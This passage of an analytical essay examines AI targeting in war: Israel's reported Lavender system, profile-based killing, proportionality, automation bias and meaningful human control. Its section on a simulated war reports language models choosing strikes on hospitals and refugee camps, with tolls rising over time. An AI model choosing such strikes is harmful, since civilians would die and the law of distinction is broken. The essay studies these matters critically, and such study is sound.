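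Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army attacked only senior militants in their homes, after officers had built a case against each one. After 7 October it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be attacked at home. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or the reasons for each selection. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

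A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He mainly checked that the person was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings. In the invented example, if half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, this check would reduce the share of errors from 42 to 26 per cent, but it would leave every civilian man on the list.

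The sources also said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that they had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If so, the program was partly doing what the data scientists had trained it to do. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days with too few targets.

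The third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when they entered their family home. The air force then bombed the house, often at night. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The air force could therefore kill the wrong man even when the prediction about the phone's former owner was correct.

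Two sources described a fixed limit on civilian deaths for each junior suspect. One put it at 15 and the other at 20. B. recalled that the limit later dropped to five and then rose again. Sources said the army several times approved the deaths of more than 100 civilians when the target was a battalion or brigade commander.

### What the evidence supports

The army rejects much of this account in a statement reproduced in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It says analysts must independently verify every target, officers assess civilian harm separately for each strike, and it has no policy of killing tens of thousands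 of people in their homes.

The army's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with what its officers have said. In a 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find "new terrorists", and his slides, which Abraham obtained, show a machine that ranks Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm further technical details.

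Much less is publicly known about how officers used these systems. The 90 per cent figure, the 20-second reviews, the lowered thresholds and the civilian allowances all come from anonymous officers. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000, two described the 15 or 20 permitted deaths, and one gave the figure of 20 seconds. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's reporting is not fully independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

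Some of the sources had no obvious wish to discredit the army. Abraham said in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *+972 and Local Call* that he speaks both to whistleblowers and to people who talk openly because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified. B. defended the statistical approach.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that the army is describing how it designed the tools and the procedure, while the officers are describing what happened under pressure. He points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. As further evidence of haste, he cites the army's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. That figure is official, but it is weak evidence about Lavender, because by Abraham's account officers received permission to adopt its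 lists only about two weeks into the war. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former American military lawyer, objects to relying on unnamed sources and argues that such technology can reduce harm to civilians.

If the 90 per cent figure is correct, it is more informative than overall accuracy because it describes the people Lavender selected. It corresponds to the 58 per cent in the invented example. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them had no affiliation with Hamas. It may not have held, because the officers checked one sample and then kept moving the threshold. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a person could be affiliated without being a fighter.

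In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) conclude that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. If each target has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a civilian, the chance that none of 100 strikes targets a civilian is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

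They argue that this breaches the rules on distinction and proportionality. But any army that attacks thousands of people will almost certainly misidentify some, and the law does not forbid every war in which this happens. Their argument from precautions is stronger. If officers know that one name in ten is wrong and have time to review the intelligence on a man asleep at home, but check only his sex, they have not done everything feasible to verify the target. Elliott likewise thinks the lists could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had examined each name.

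### Killing on a profile

Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who drive at night and visit an enemy depot are fighters, and that one of the other ten is a baker. McMahan argues that liability depends on a person's own conduct, so what the other 99 people do does not affect whether the army may kill the baker. If he has done nothing to make himself liable, he keeps his right to life whatever score the system gives him. The army wrongs him by killing him, though its evidence may excuse the officers.

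This does not yet show that a profile is worse than other evidence. A scout who sees a man carrying a rocket launcher can be mistaken too. Legal philosophers have studied the difference through a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people are watching, but only 499 have paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, he probably did not pay, yet it seems wrong for a court to rule against him on that basis. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) argued that such evidence lacks a causal connection with what this spectator did. A photograph of him climbing the fence has one, since his climbing is part of what caused it. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) proposed a related test, which is whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accusation were false.

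Some of the data behind a score could pass this test. If an intercepted call records a man accepting orders to plant a bomb, the recording would probably not exist if he had not agreed. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant fails the test, since the militant's cousin would be in the group whether or not he fought. Opacity adds a further problem, because a reviewer who does not know which data produced a score cannot tell whether it rests on any evidence about what the person did. Davidovic (2025), in *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, gives the related example of an officer who learns that a person is 60 per cent likely to be a civilian. Knowing why would help the officer reduce the danger to her and help others judge afterwards whether he was justified in risking her life.

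A defender of profiles can reply that war differs from a trial. If a court wrongly rules for the spectator, the organisers lose the price of a ticket, whereas an army that spares a fighter may lose soldiers the next day. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence when the danger is close, but a poor reason to bomb a junior member at home when nobody has established that he fights.

In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. On this view, a score does not make anyone liable to attack, but it affects how seriously the army wrongs a target who turns out to be innocent. Killing a civilian at a 42 per cent risk of error is therefore worse than killing one at a 1 per cent risk. Lazar has also challenged McMahan on how much responsibility makes a person liable. If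 a little is enough, many civilians who support a war effort become legitimate targets, and if it takes a lot, many soldiers do not qualify. Developers who label civil defence workers as militants have in effect treated very little responsibility as enough, probably without meaning to take a position on the question.

Armies killed people for fitting a profile before Lavender. In American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, drone crews attacked people without knowing their names, because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with militants. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that sceptics within the government thought the criteria too lax, since men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2013) examined each reported signature, accepting some, such as transporting weapons, and rejecting others, such as being a man of military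 age in an area where militants operate.

Heller could do this because each signature was a short description that a lawyer could assess. Nobody can do the same for a score that combines hundreds of features in an unknown way. Leaked American slides published by The Intercept in 2015 show how such a score can go wrong. An experimental program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His job involved interviewing militants, so he travelled and made calls much as a courier would.

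### Surrender and injury

A fighter can also regain his protection from attack within seconds if he clearly surrenders, or is too badly wounded to defend himself, and commits no hostile act. A score based on months of phone records will not change when he surrenders, and may not change even when he leaves the group. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a former member of Hamas still counted as an operative, and called the boundary vague.

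A weapon with a camera could in principle do better. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew watching the video dropped him a note and guided him to their lines. An autonomous weapon's software would have to recognise the gesture itself. Robert Sparrow (2015) doubts that machines can reliably recognise surrender, because it depends on the person's intentions and the circumstances. Raised hands may be a surrender, a greeting or a trick. Enemy soldiers could get past a weapon that spares everyone who raises his hands, but a weapon that ignores the gesture will kill people who have given up. Injury is hard to recognise for similar reasons, since a man lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious or taking aim.

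Human soldiers face the same uncertainty, but a soldier on the ground can shout an order and see whether the person obeys. Artillery crews can't, but that does not make artillery illegal. The objection is therefore strongest against weapons that replace soldiers at close range, where an enemy would otherwise have had a real chance to surrender.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case for letting machines select targets. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and related work, he argues that critics should compare robots with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating them. Soldiers are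 afraid, tired and sometimes vengeful, and under stress they fit what they see to what they expect. A robot has no such emotions. It also need not protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence before firing, even if it is destroyed as a result. Arkin argues that if future robots kill fewer noncombatants than soldiers do, armies may have a moral duty to use them, though he does not claim that existing robots are good enough.

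The duty of precautions supports him, because it requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm where feasible. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would mistakenly kill 20 civilians, while machines would achieve the same military result and kill 10. Before the attack, a resident who does not know whether she will be among the victims has strong reason to prefer the machines. It would be hard to justify to her why she must face twice the risk so that, if she dies, a human will have made the mistake. She might not care whether anyone could explain the machines' output.

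This argument works best if the machines lower the risk for everyone. A profile may instead concentrate the risk on people who resemble fighters, such as the baker, the militant's cousin or the journalist. Total deaths could fall while these people become much less safe than they were with soldiers. They could then reasonably object, even though most of their neighbours would not.

The argument also assumes that the army attacks the same number of targets whether officers or a program pick them. If officers pick 100 targets and 20 per cent are wrong, the army attacks 20 civilians. If a program picks 10,000 and only 10 per cent are wrong, the army attacks 1,000. Renic and Schwarz, whom Elliott quotes, believe that systems like those in Gaza serve to expand the list of targets, not to refine it. An army can reply that killing more fighters shortens the war, but it would have to show this.

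B. defended Lavender on much the same grounds as Arkin defends robots. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he said that the machine "did it coldly". But he also said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October and that superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. People under that pressure set the threshold, so human emotion still entered the process even though the machine had none.

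There is little evidence comparing humans with machines at this task. Human analysts make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, the US military tracked an aid worker around Kabul by drone for about eight hours, mistook his water containers for explosives, and killed him and nine others, seven of them children. One direct comparison involved tanks rather than people. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while the Maven software was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so those figures are poor evidence about current systems.

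The best-known accuracy figure for predicting who is a fighter is Lavender's reported 90 per cent, but Abraham's sources did not describe a similar check of targets that officers had chosen without it. Davidovic proposes that armies use such algorithms only when they significantly improve operational effectiveness over decisions made without AI, and that states agree on how to measure this numerically. An army could apply her test to distinction by giving the same intelligence files to analysts with and without the software. It would have to use files on people whose status it had established in some other way, and count separately the fighters each group missed and the civilians each group marked for attack.

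## Can a model judge whether civilian harm is proportionate?

Even when a target is certainly a fighter, the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking him if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive.

Judges apply the proportionality rule from the attacker's position. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that military investigators must do the same. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gillard (2018) calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial, but there are disputes about how to apply it.

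### Predicting harm and weighing it

To apply the proportionality rule, a commander first predicts what an attack will do to civilians and to the enemy, then judges whether the civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A model may do the first step well. An army that counts the dead after its strikes can check whether the model's estimates are better than its analysts', and an opaque model could pass that test.

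There is no such test for the second step. Nobody can find out by looking at the rubble whether eight deaths were too many for a bridge. The two sides of the comparison also have no common unit, since planners count harm in deaths and injuries but describe advantage in terms such as tanks destroyed or hours of delay. The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, describes what is missing as a coefficient, *k*:

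permitted civilian deaths = *k* × military value

He adds that nobody can say what the coefficient should be, and that military value is a subjective judgement. How to weigh the harm is also disputed. Provost and Wijenayake, two legal scholars, argue that harm to a child must count for more than harm to an adult.

The law counts only concrete and direct military advantages, which makes it hard to measure both military advantage and civilian harm in lives. If destroying a depot would shorten the war by a day, and 30 people die each day, its destruction could be valued at 30 lives, but a shorter war may be too indirect an advantage to count. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticises Israeli experts for weighing civilian harm against the survival of the state rather than against something like the destruction of a tank. If the harm from every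 attack is weighed against the survival of the state, almost no number of deaths will look excessive.

Developers could also train a model on past attacks that officers had labelled as excessive or acceptable. The model would learn how those officers weighed civilian harm against military advantage. If it were opaque, a commander given the answer "proportionate" could not tell how many civilian deaths would have changed that answer. Opacity is especially harmful here because the commander is responsible for a moral judgement that they cannot examine.

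### How armies estimate civilian deaths

The first step in weighing civilian harm is to estimate it, which armies call collateral damage estimation. In a simplified version of the American method, planners work out how far a weapon's effects will reach, identify the buildings within that distance, and look up how many people such buildings usually hold by day and by night. They then multiply by the share of those people the weapon would probably kill or injure. To use invented numbers, suppose a weapon would reach 2,000 square metres of housing that holds 15 people per 1,000 square metres at night, and would harm 40 per cent of them. The estimate is then 2 × 15 × 0.4 = 12 people. Planners can lower it by choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour.

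Such tables describe a typical building, which may be very different from the target at the time of the strike. Abraham's sources described a similar weakness in software that Israel's army used in Gaza. The software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half had left, a house of ten counted as a house of five. But families tend to flee together, so the house was more likely to hold ten people or none than five. A model that used recent drone video could well do better.

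American commanders have compared these estimates with a cut-off called the non-combatant casualty value. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two past cut-offs, 30 expected deaths in Iraq in 2003 and 35 for strikes in Afghan towns in 2008. Both figures come from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who relied on leaks and testimony. If an estimate was above the cut-off, a higher authority, in some cases the Secretary of Defense or the president, decided whether to strike. A strike below the cut-off was not automatically lawful, because a commander still had to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. The allowances that Abraham's sources described in Gaza seem to have worked more like permission to strike.

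### Why a limit is not a judgement

Suppose an army programs its software to approve any strike on a military target with an expected toll of no more than five civilians. One strike, on a weapons store, will certainly kill four civilian workers who are always on site. Another store stands beside a hall that is usually empty, but there is a 10 per cent chance that forty people are inside, and the strike would kill them all. The expected tolls are the same:

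1 × 4 = 4

0.1 × 40 = 4

The software approves both strikes, but a careful commander would treat them differently. She can send a drone to look through the windows of the hall and attack only if it is empty, bringing the expected toll close to zero, but more information won't save the four workers. She may also think that four deaths are acceptable for a weapons store and forty are not, in which case the second strike carries a 10 per cent chance of a result she would never have knowingly accepted. The average doesn't show that she should look first or how much weight to give that chance.

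An average can also hide doubt about whether the people at risk are civilians. In a hypothetical case from an article on the legal website Just Security, attackers have verified that a building is a military objective and know that a strike will almost certainly kill the people nearby. They suspect that these people are fighters but have serious doubts, and if the people are civilians, their deaths would be excessive. If there are ten of them and a program gives each a 60 per cent chance of being a fighter, the expected civilian toll is 10 × 0.4 = 4, which is again below the limit. The article argues that a commander who tries and fails to verify that an attack is proportionate must refrain from attacking, because otherwise she would have less reason to check.

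A fixed limit also ignores the target's military value. A limit of five would permit five civilian deaths to kill a single courier but forbid six to destroy a rocket launcher about to fire on a city. An army could set a separate limit for each type of target, but someone would still have to choose the numbers, and the value of a courier or a launcher depends on what is happening in the battle.

Finally, a limit of five civilian deaths per strike permits 500 deaths over 100 strikes, though each strike looks modest. The legal rule of proportionality does little to prevent this because it weighs the harm expected from a specific attack, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains. JURIST adds that the rule can never apply to a conflict as a whole. Just war theory does require the whole war to be proportionate, but that judgement is for a government, not a targeting officer. Human commanders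 work under the same rule, so software did not create this gap. But an officer who has personally weighed 99 strikes may notice that they are achieving very little, while the software will approve the hundredth on the same terms as the first.

### How far experts disagree

All this may suggest that armies should leave judgments of proportionality to people. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people make them. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

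Each participant read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base, and was told that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it put no civilians at risk, permissible almost regardless of how many civilians would die, or permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to specify. They could also say they had no reasoned answer.

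The academics and officers understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and they tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they disagreed widely about how many deaths to allow. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a fuller report in Hebrew, gives the median answer of those who named a number. The brackets show the range of the middle half of the answers.

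| | Headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Neither combat experience among the officers nor academic field among the scholars made a real difference. But Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

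These results undermine the idea that human judgement is a safe standard. If an attack on the headquarters would kill 200 civilians, at least a quarter of the academics who named a number would call it excessive, and at least a quarter would accept it. All of them are presumably reasonable and well informed, so the tribunal's test gives no clear answer in such a case. The test is reliable only for condemning attacks that nearly everyone would reject. Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* also reports a warning from the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen that gut instinct and emotion can cut short deliberation about proportionality.

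The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement. Its participants had only short descriptions, while a real commander knows much more about the target and can often consult a lawyer. She also judges one attack with one estimate of civilian harm, and rarely needs to name the highest toll she would accept. Officers who name different maximums might still agree about most of the attacks they face.

The results also don't show that a model would judge better. Developers could train one to give the median answer for the headquarters, but that would be 125 if they asked the academics and 50 if they asked the officers. The model would at least be consistent, which has some value, since two villages beside identical targets should receive the same protection. But a consistent model could still be wrong. Nobody could show that it was more accurate than the officers without knowing the right answers,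 and the experts could not agree on them.

Cohen proposes that the law should focus instead on how an army reaches its decision and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Software could help by recording the estimates and alternatives that planners considered. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), by three of the experiment's authors, suggests approaching the principle through virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. On this approach, it matters whether a commander took the civilians' lives as seriously as a decent person would. A program that compares an estimate with a limit cannot show that concern for her, though she might show it in choosing the limit.

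### What language models chose in a simulated war

Some armies want AI to help with whole plans as well as single targets. Thunderforge, an American project begun in 2025, is meant to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wars. In a white paper, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB imagine a chat assistant that helps an operator find a permissible target while implicitly taking account of the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. They insist that a human must remain the "final and sole decision-maker".

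Drinkall tested how three language models behave when they choose targets themselves. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries in an imaginary 14-turn air conflict. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and cyber operations as well as 15 kinds of strike. Five of these hit military targets, five hit places with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five hit purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

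To compare the models' tolerance for harm, Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target a death toll, based on the average of three real attacks. The toll was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 221 for a residential area.

| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 | about 2 in 3 |
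| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Average toll per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Average toll per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

Proportionality is a question only for the strikes on dual-use targets, because the strikes on hospitals and refugee camps already violate distinction. The benchmark assigns no value to the military advantage of destroying the dual-use targets, so it cannot show whether any of these strikes was excessive, and Drinkall does not claim that it does.

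The models also chose civilian targets less often than the first row might suggest. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of them. Drinkall accepts that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. No human players faced the same choices for comparison, and the three companies have since replaced these models.

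The differences between the models matter more than the totals. In the same scenarios, LLaMA struck civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini, a statistically significant gap, although GPT-4o's rate was not clearly different from either. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. It could easily make that choice without noticing, because the model's tolerance for harm is not stated as a number that a lawyer could question. The average toll also rose as the simulations went on, so an army that tested only the opening moves would have underestimated it.

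### Setting values in advance

A commander could instead do the weighing beforehand and have a machine apply her decision. The philosopher Kate Devitt argues for this in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, similar to the advance care directives that patients write to tell doctors how to treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves.

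Devitt proposes that commanders work with the system in simulations before an operation. The simulations would slow down a system that acts too fast for people to follow, and speed up one that spends weeks crossing an ocean. Commanders would then set out what the system may do and take responsibility for it. Her main reason is that careful thought cannot be hurried, so in a very fast battle it has to happen in advance. She leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this to work.

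The opposing view is that proportionality requires human judgement in the situation itself. Devitt notes that the ICRC wants people to supervise autonomous weapons and to be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I gives this view some support, because it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. The lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Drinkall cites, points out that international humanitarian law addresses only human beings, so the duty to cancel belongs to a person even when a machine carries out the attack.

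The two views lead to different conclusions when the military advantage changes during an attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle near a bridge and destroy it before an enemy brigade crosses at dusk. She sets a limit of eight civilian deaths because stopping the brigade would save a besieged town. The brigade surrenders at four o'clock, but the drone still attacks because it correctly identifies the bridge and correctly predicts six civilian deaths, which is within her limit. The harm is excessive because destroying the bridge no longer achieves anything.

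The advantage can also grow. If the brigade brings up rocket launchers and prepares to fire on the town from the bridge, stopping it might justify more than eight deaths, but the drone will not strike if it predicts nine.

A good directive can cover changes the commander foresees. She could tell the drone to attack a bridge only if it detects armoured vehicles approaching and only before six o'clock. But she cannot list everything that might alter the bridge's value, such as a ceasefire or her own army's decision to cross it the next morning.

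But a human supervisor will not necessarily do better. She has to hear about the surrender, realise that it affects the bridge, and still be able to call off the drone. An operator who watches only the video may not find out about the surrender. Armies already act on judgements made in advance. A cruise missile may fly for half an hour, and the commander's reasons for firing it may no longer hold when it arrives.

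How much this matters depends largely on how long the machine acts alone and how quickly the advantage can change. A ship's automatic gun takes seconds to engage an incoming missile. The value of saving the ship stays the same in that time, and a sailor would have no time to reconsider, so a limit set in advance is about as good as human judgement could be. But the advantage of an attack can change while a drone circles over a town for twelve hours, so the drone's permission to attack should lapse every hour or so unless someone who knows how the battle is going renews it.

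## Does a human who approves each strike keep control of it?

Armies often respond to worries about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves every strike. In principle she can catch the software's mistakes, weigh factors it has no data on, and answer for the result. Whether she does any of this depends on what she knows, how much time she has, and what happens to her if she refuses to approve a strike.

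### What an approval adds

Suppose a program lists 100 people as fighters, but ten of them are civilians. If the officer who reviews the list rejects names at random, about a tenth of the remaining names will still be civilians, however many she rejects. She improves the list only if she rejects civilians at a higher rate than fighters. If she catches eight of the ten civilians and wrongly rejects one fighter in twenty, two civilians and about 86 fighters remain, and the share of errors falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

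To catch the program's mistakes, an officer needs information that the program lacked or misread, but if she is reviewing a score based on phone records, she may have only the same records. Opacity makes this worse because she can't tell which evidence the program has already used. If she finds that a man often phones a known militant, she may take the calls as confirmation of his high score when they are the reason for it.

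The person approving a strike also needs time. Sometimes there is inherently little of it, as with a nuclear missile, which typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. Amoroso and colleagues call this inherent scarcity of time. They doubt that faster software relieves it, since people must use some of the minutes it saves to check whether its alarm is real. Scarcity is induced, in their terms, when commanders expect officers to keep pace with a machine. Their example is Gaza, where intelligence sources said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

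If a proper review takes two hours, 100 targets a day require 200 hours of work, or 25 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With five analysts, each target gets 24 minutes. One person would finish the whole list in 33 minutes at the 20 seconds per target that one Israeli officer reported. A commander who finds that reviews take too long can add analysts, approve fewer targets or shorten the reviews, but only shortening them reduces protection for the people on the list. Some targets are urgent, such as a rocket crew about to fire, but a suspect asleep at home usually is not.

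The pace may have risen since. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a *Washington Post* report that the American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but careful review at that pace would have required many people.

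An officer may also have personal reasons to approve a strike. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that someone who overrules a machine will be blamed if this goes badly, whereas someone who follows it can blame the machine. War strengthens this incentive, because an inquiry may trace the refusal to her if a man she spared later kills soldiers, while the army may never learn that a man she agreed to target was a baker. An army could partly correct this by auditing a random sample of approvals and requiring officers to record their reasons for accepting targets as well as for rejecting them.

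Finally, the program's suggestion affects how she thinks. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people under pressure tend to build a story from whatever is in front of them and overlook what is missing. The officer sees a name on a screen, but the evidence that would clear that person may be in another agency's files. People also tend to stay close to the first answer they hear. An obvious remedy is to make the officer reach her own view before she sees the program's suggestion.

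### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available contrary evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission in which people gave their own answer before hearing a machine's. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed. It stood in the room for about half of the 135 participants and appeared on a screen for the rest. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its answers were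 random.

Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. Accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8 per cent.

If the first answers were as accurate in the rounds where the robot went on to disagree as in the other rounds, these figures imply that participants abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. So they could still tell, to some extent, when they had been wrong. But about 72 of every 100 first answers were right. Participants abandoned 38 of these and corrected 20 of the other 28, which left them with 18 fewer right answers than if they had ignored the robot.

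Changing their minds was sometimes reasonable, since the researchers had introduced the robot as a partner with an independent view, and someone unsure of her memory may defer to a partner she believes to be better. Participants who changed their minds had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent, and participants who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to change their minds. In a second experiment, which varied how human the robot looked, participants again changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed with them. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to reproduce real military targeting.

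How readily people defer to AI also depends on how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had help from a human or an AI aid, and the researchers varied how competent they said the aid was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more prone to automation bias. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it does not prove that teaching someone about AI would change her bias in the same way.

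Neither experiment tested people deciding as soldiers, and both came before the recent expansion of military AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with officer cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets were less susceptible to automation bias and had more accurate views of AI. The study concludes that training can reduce the bias, though part of the difference may come from how the academy selects its students. The study also warns that decisions at the top of a military organisation can cause the same harm even when the operator is not biased.

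This last point makes the encouraging results from West Point less reassuring about a war like the one in Gaza. Even a perfectly calibrated officer can't find out who a man is in 20 seconds. An army can also train its people to defer to a machine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq had learned in training to trust the system's software.

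Operators can also kill people by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An operator needs to be able to tell when the machine is likely to be right, and general suspicion does not give her that ability.

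### What meaningful human control could consist of

Campaigners and diplomats want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 to distinguish real control from merely pressing a button. Most people who use it agree that approving a strike is not enough by itself, but they disagree about what would be enough.

Amoroso and colleagues extend the standard to software that only gives advice. They say the people deciding must be able to check whether a program's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, judge the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. An army would have to slow the process down wherever the stakes are high, say clearly who is responsible for what, and train its officers both to use the software and to be sceptical of it. An opaque program that labels tanks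 in photographs could meet this standard. One that predicts who is a fighter could meet it only if officers had other evidence and time to study that evidence.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general answer in 2018. They started from a theory of free will on which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. From this they derived two conditions for human control of machines. The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason not to bomb a bread van. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

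The tracking condition concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. The network that learned to recognise mud fails it, even if it has hit only tanks so far, because it would also have attacked a muddy bus. An opaque system can meet the condition, since a network might reliably respond to tanks and hold fire for buses even though nobody can say how it tells them apart. Opacity only makes it harder to know whether a system meets the condition.

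A score based on whom a man phones fails the condition even if people can fully understand it, because the relevant reason for attacking him is what he does. Officers could still make the larger system meet the condition by checking what each man is doing now, but the score itself would still fail it.

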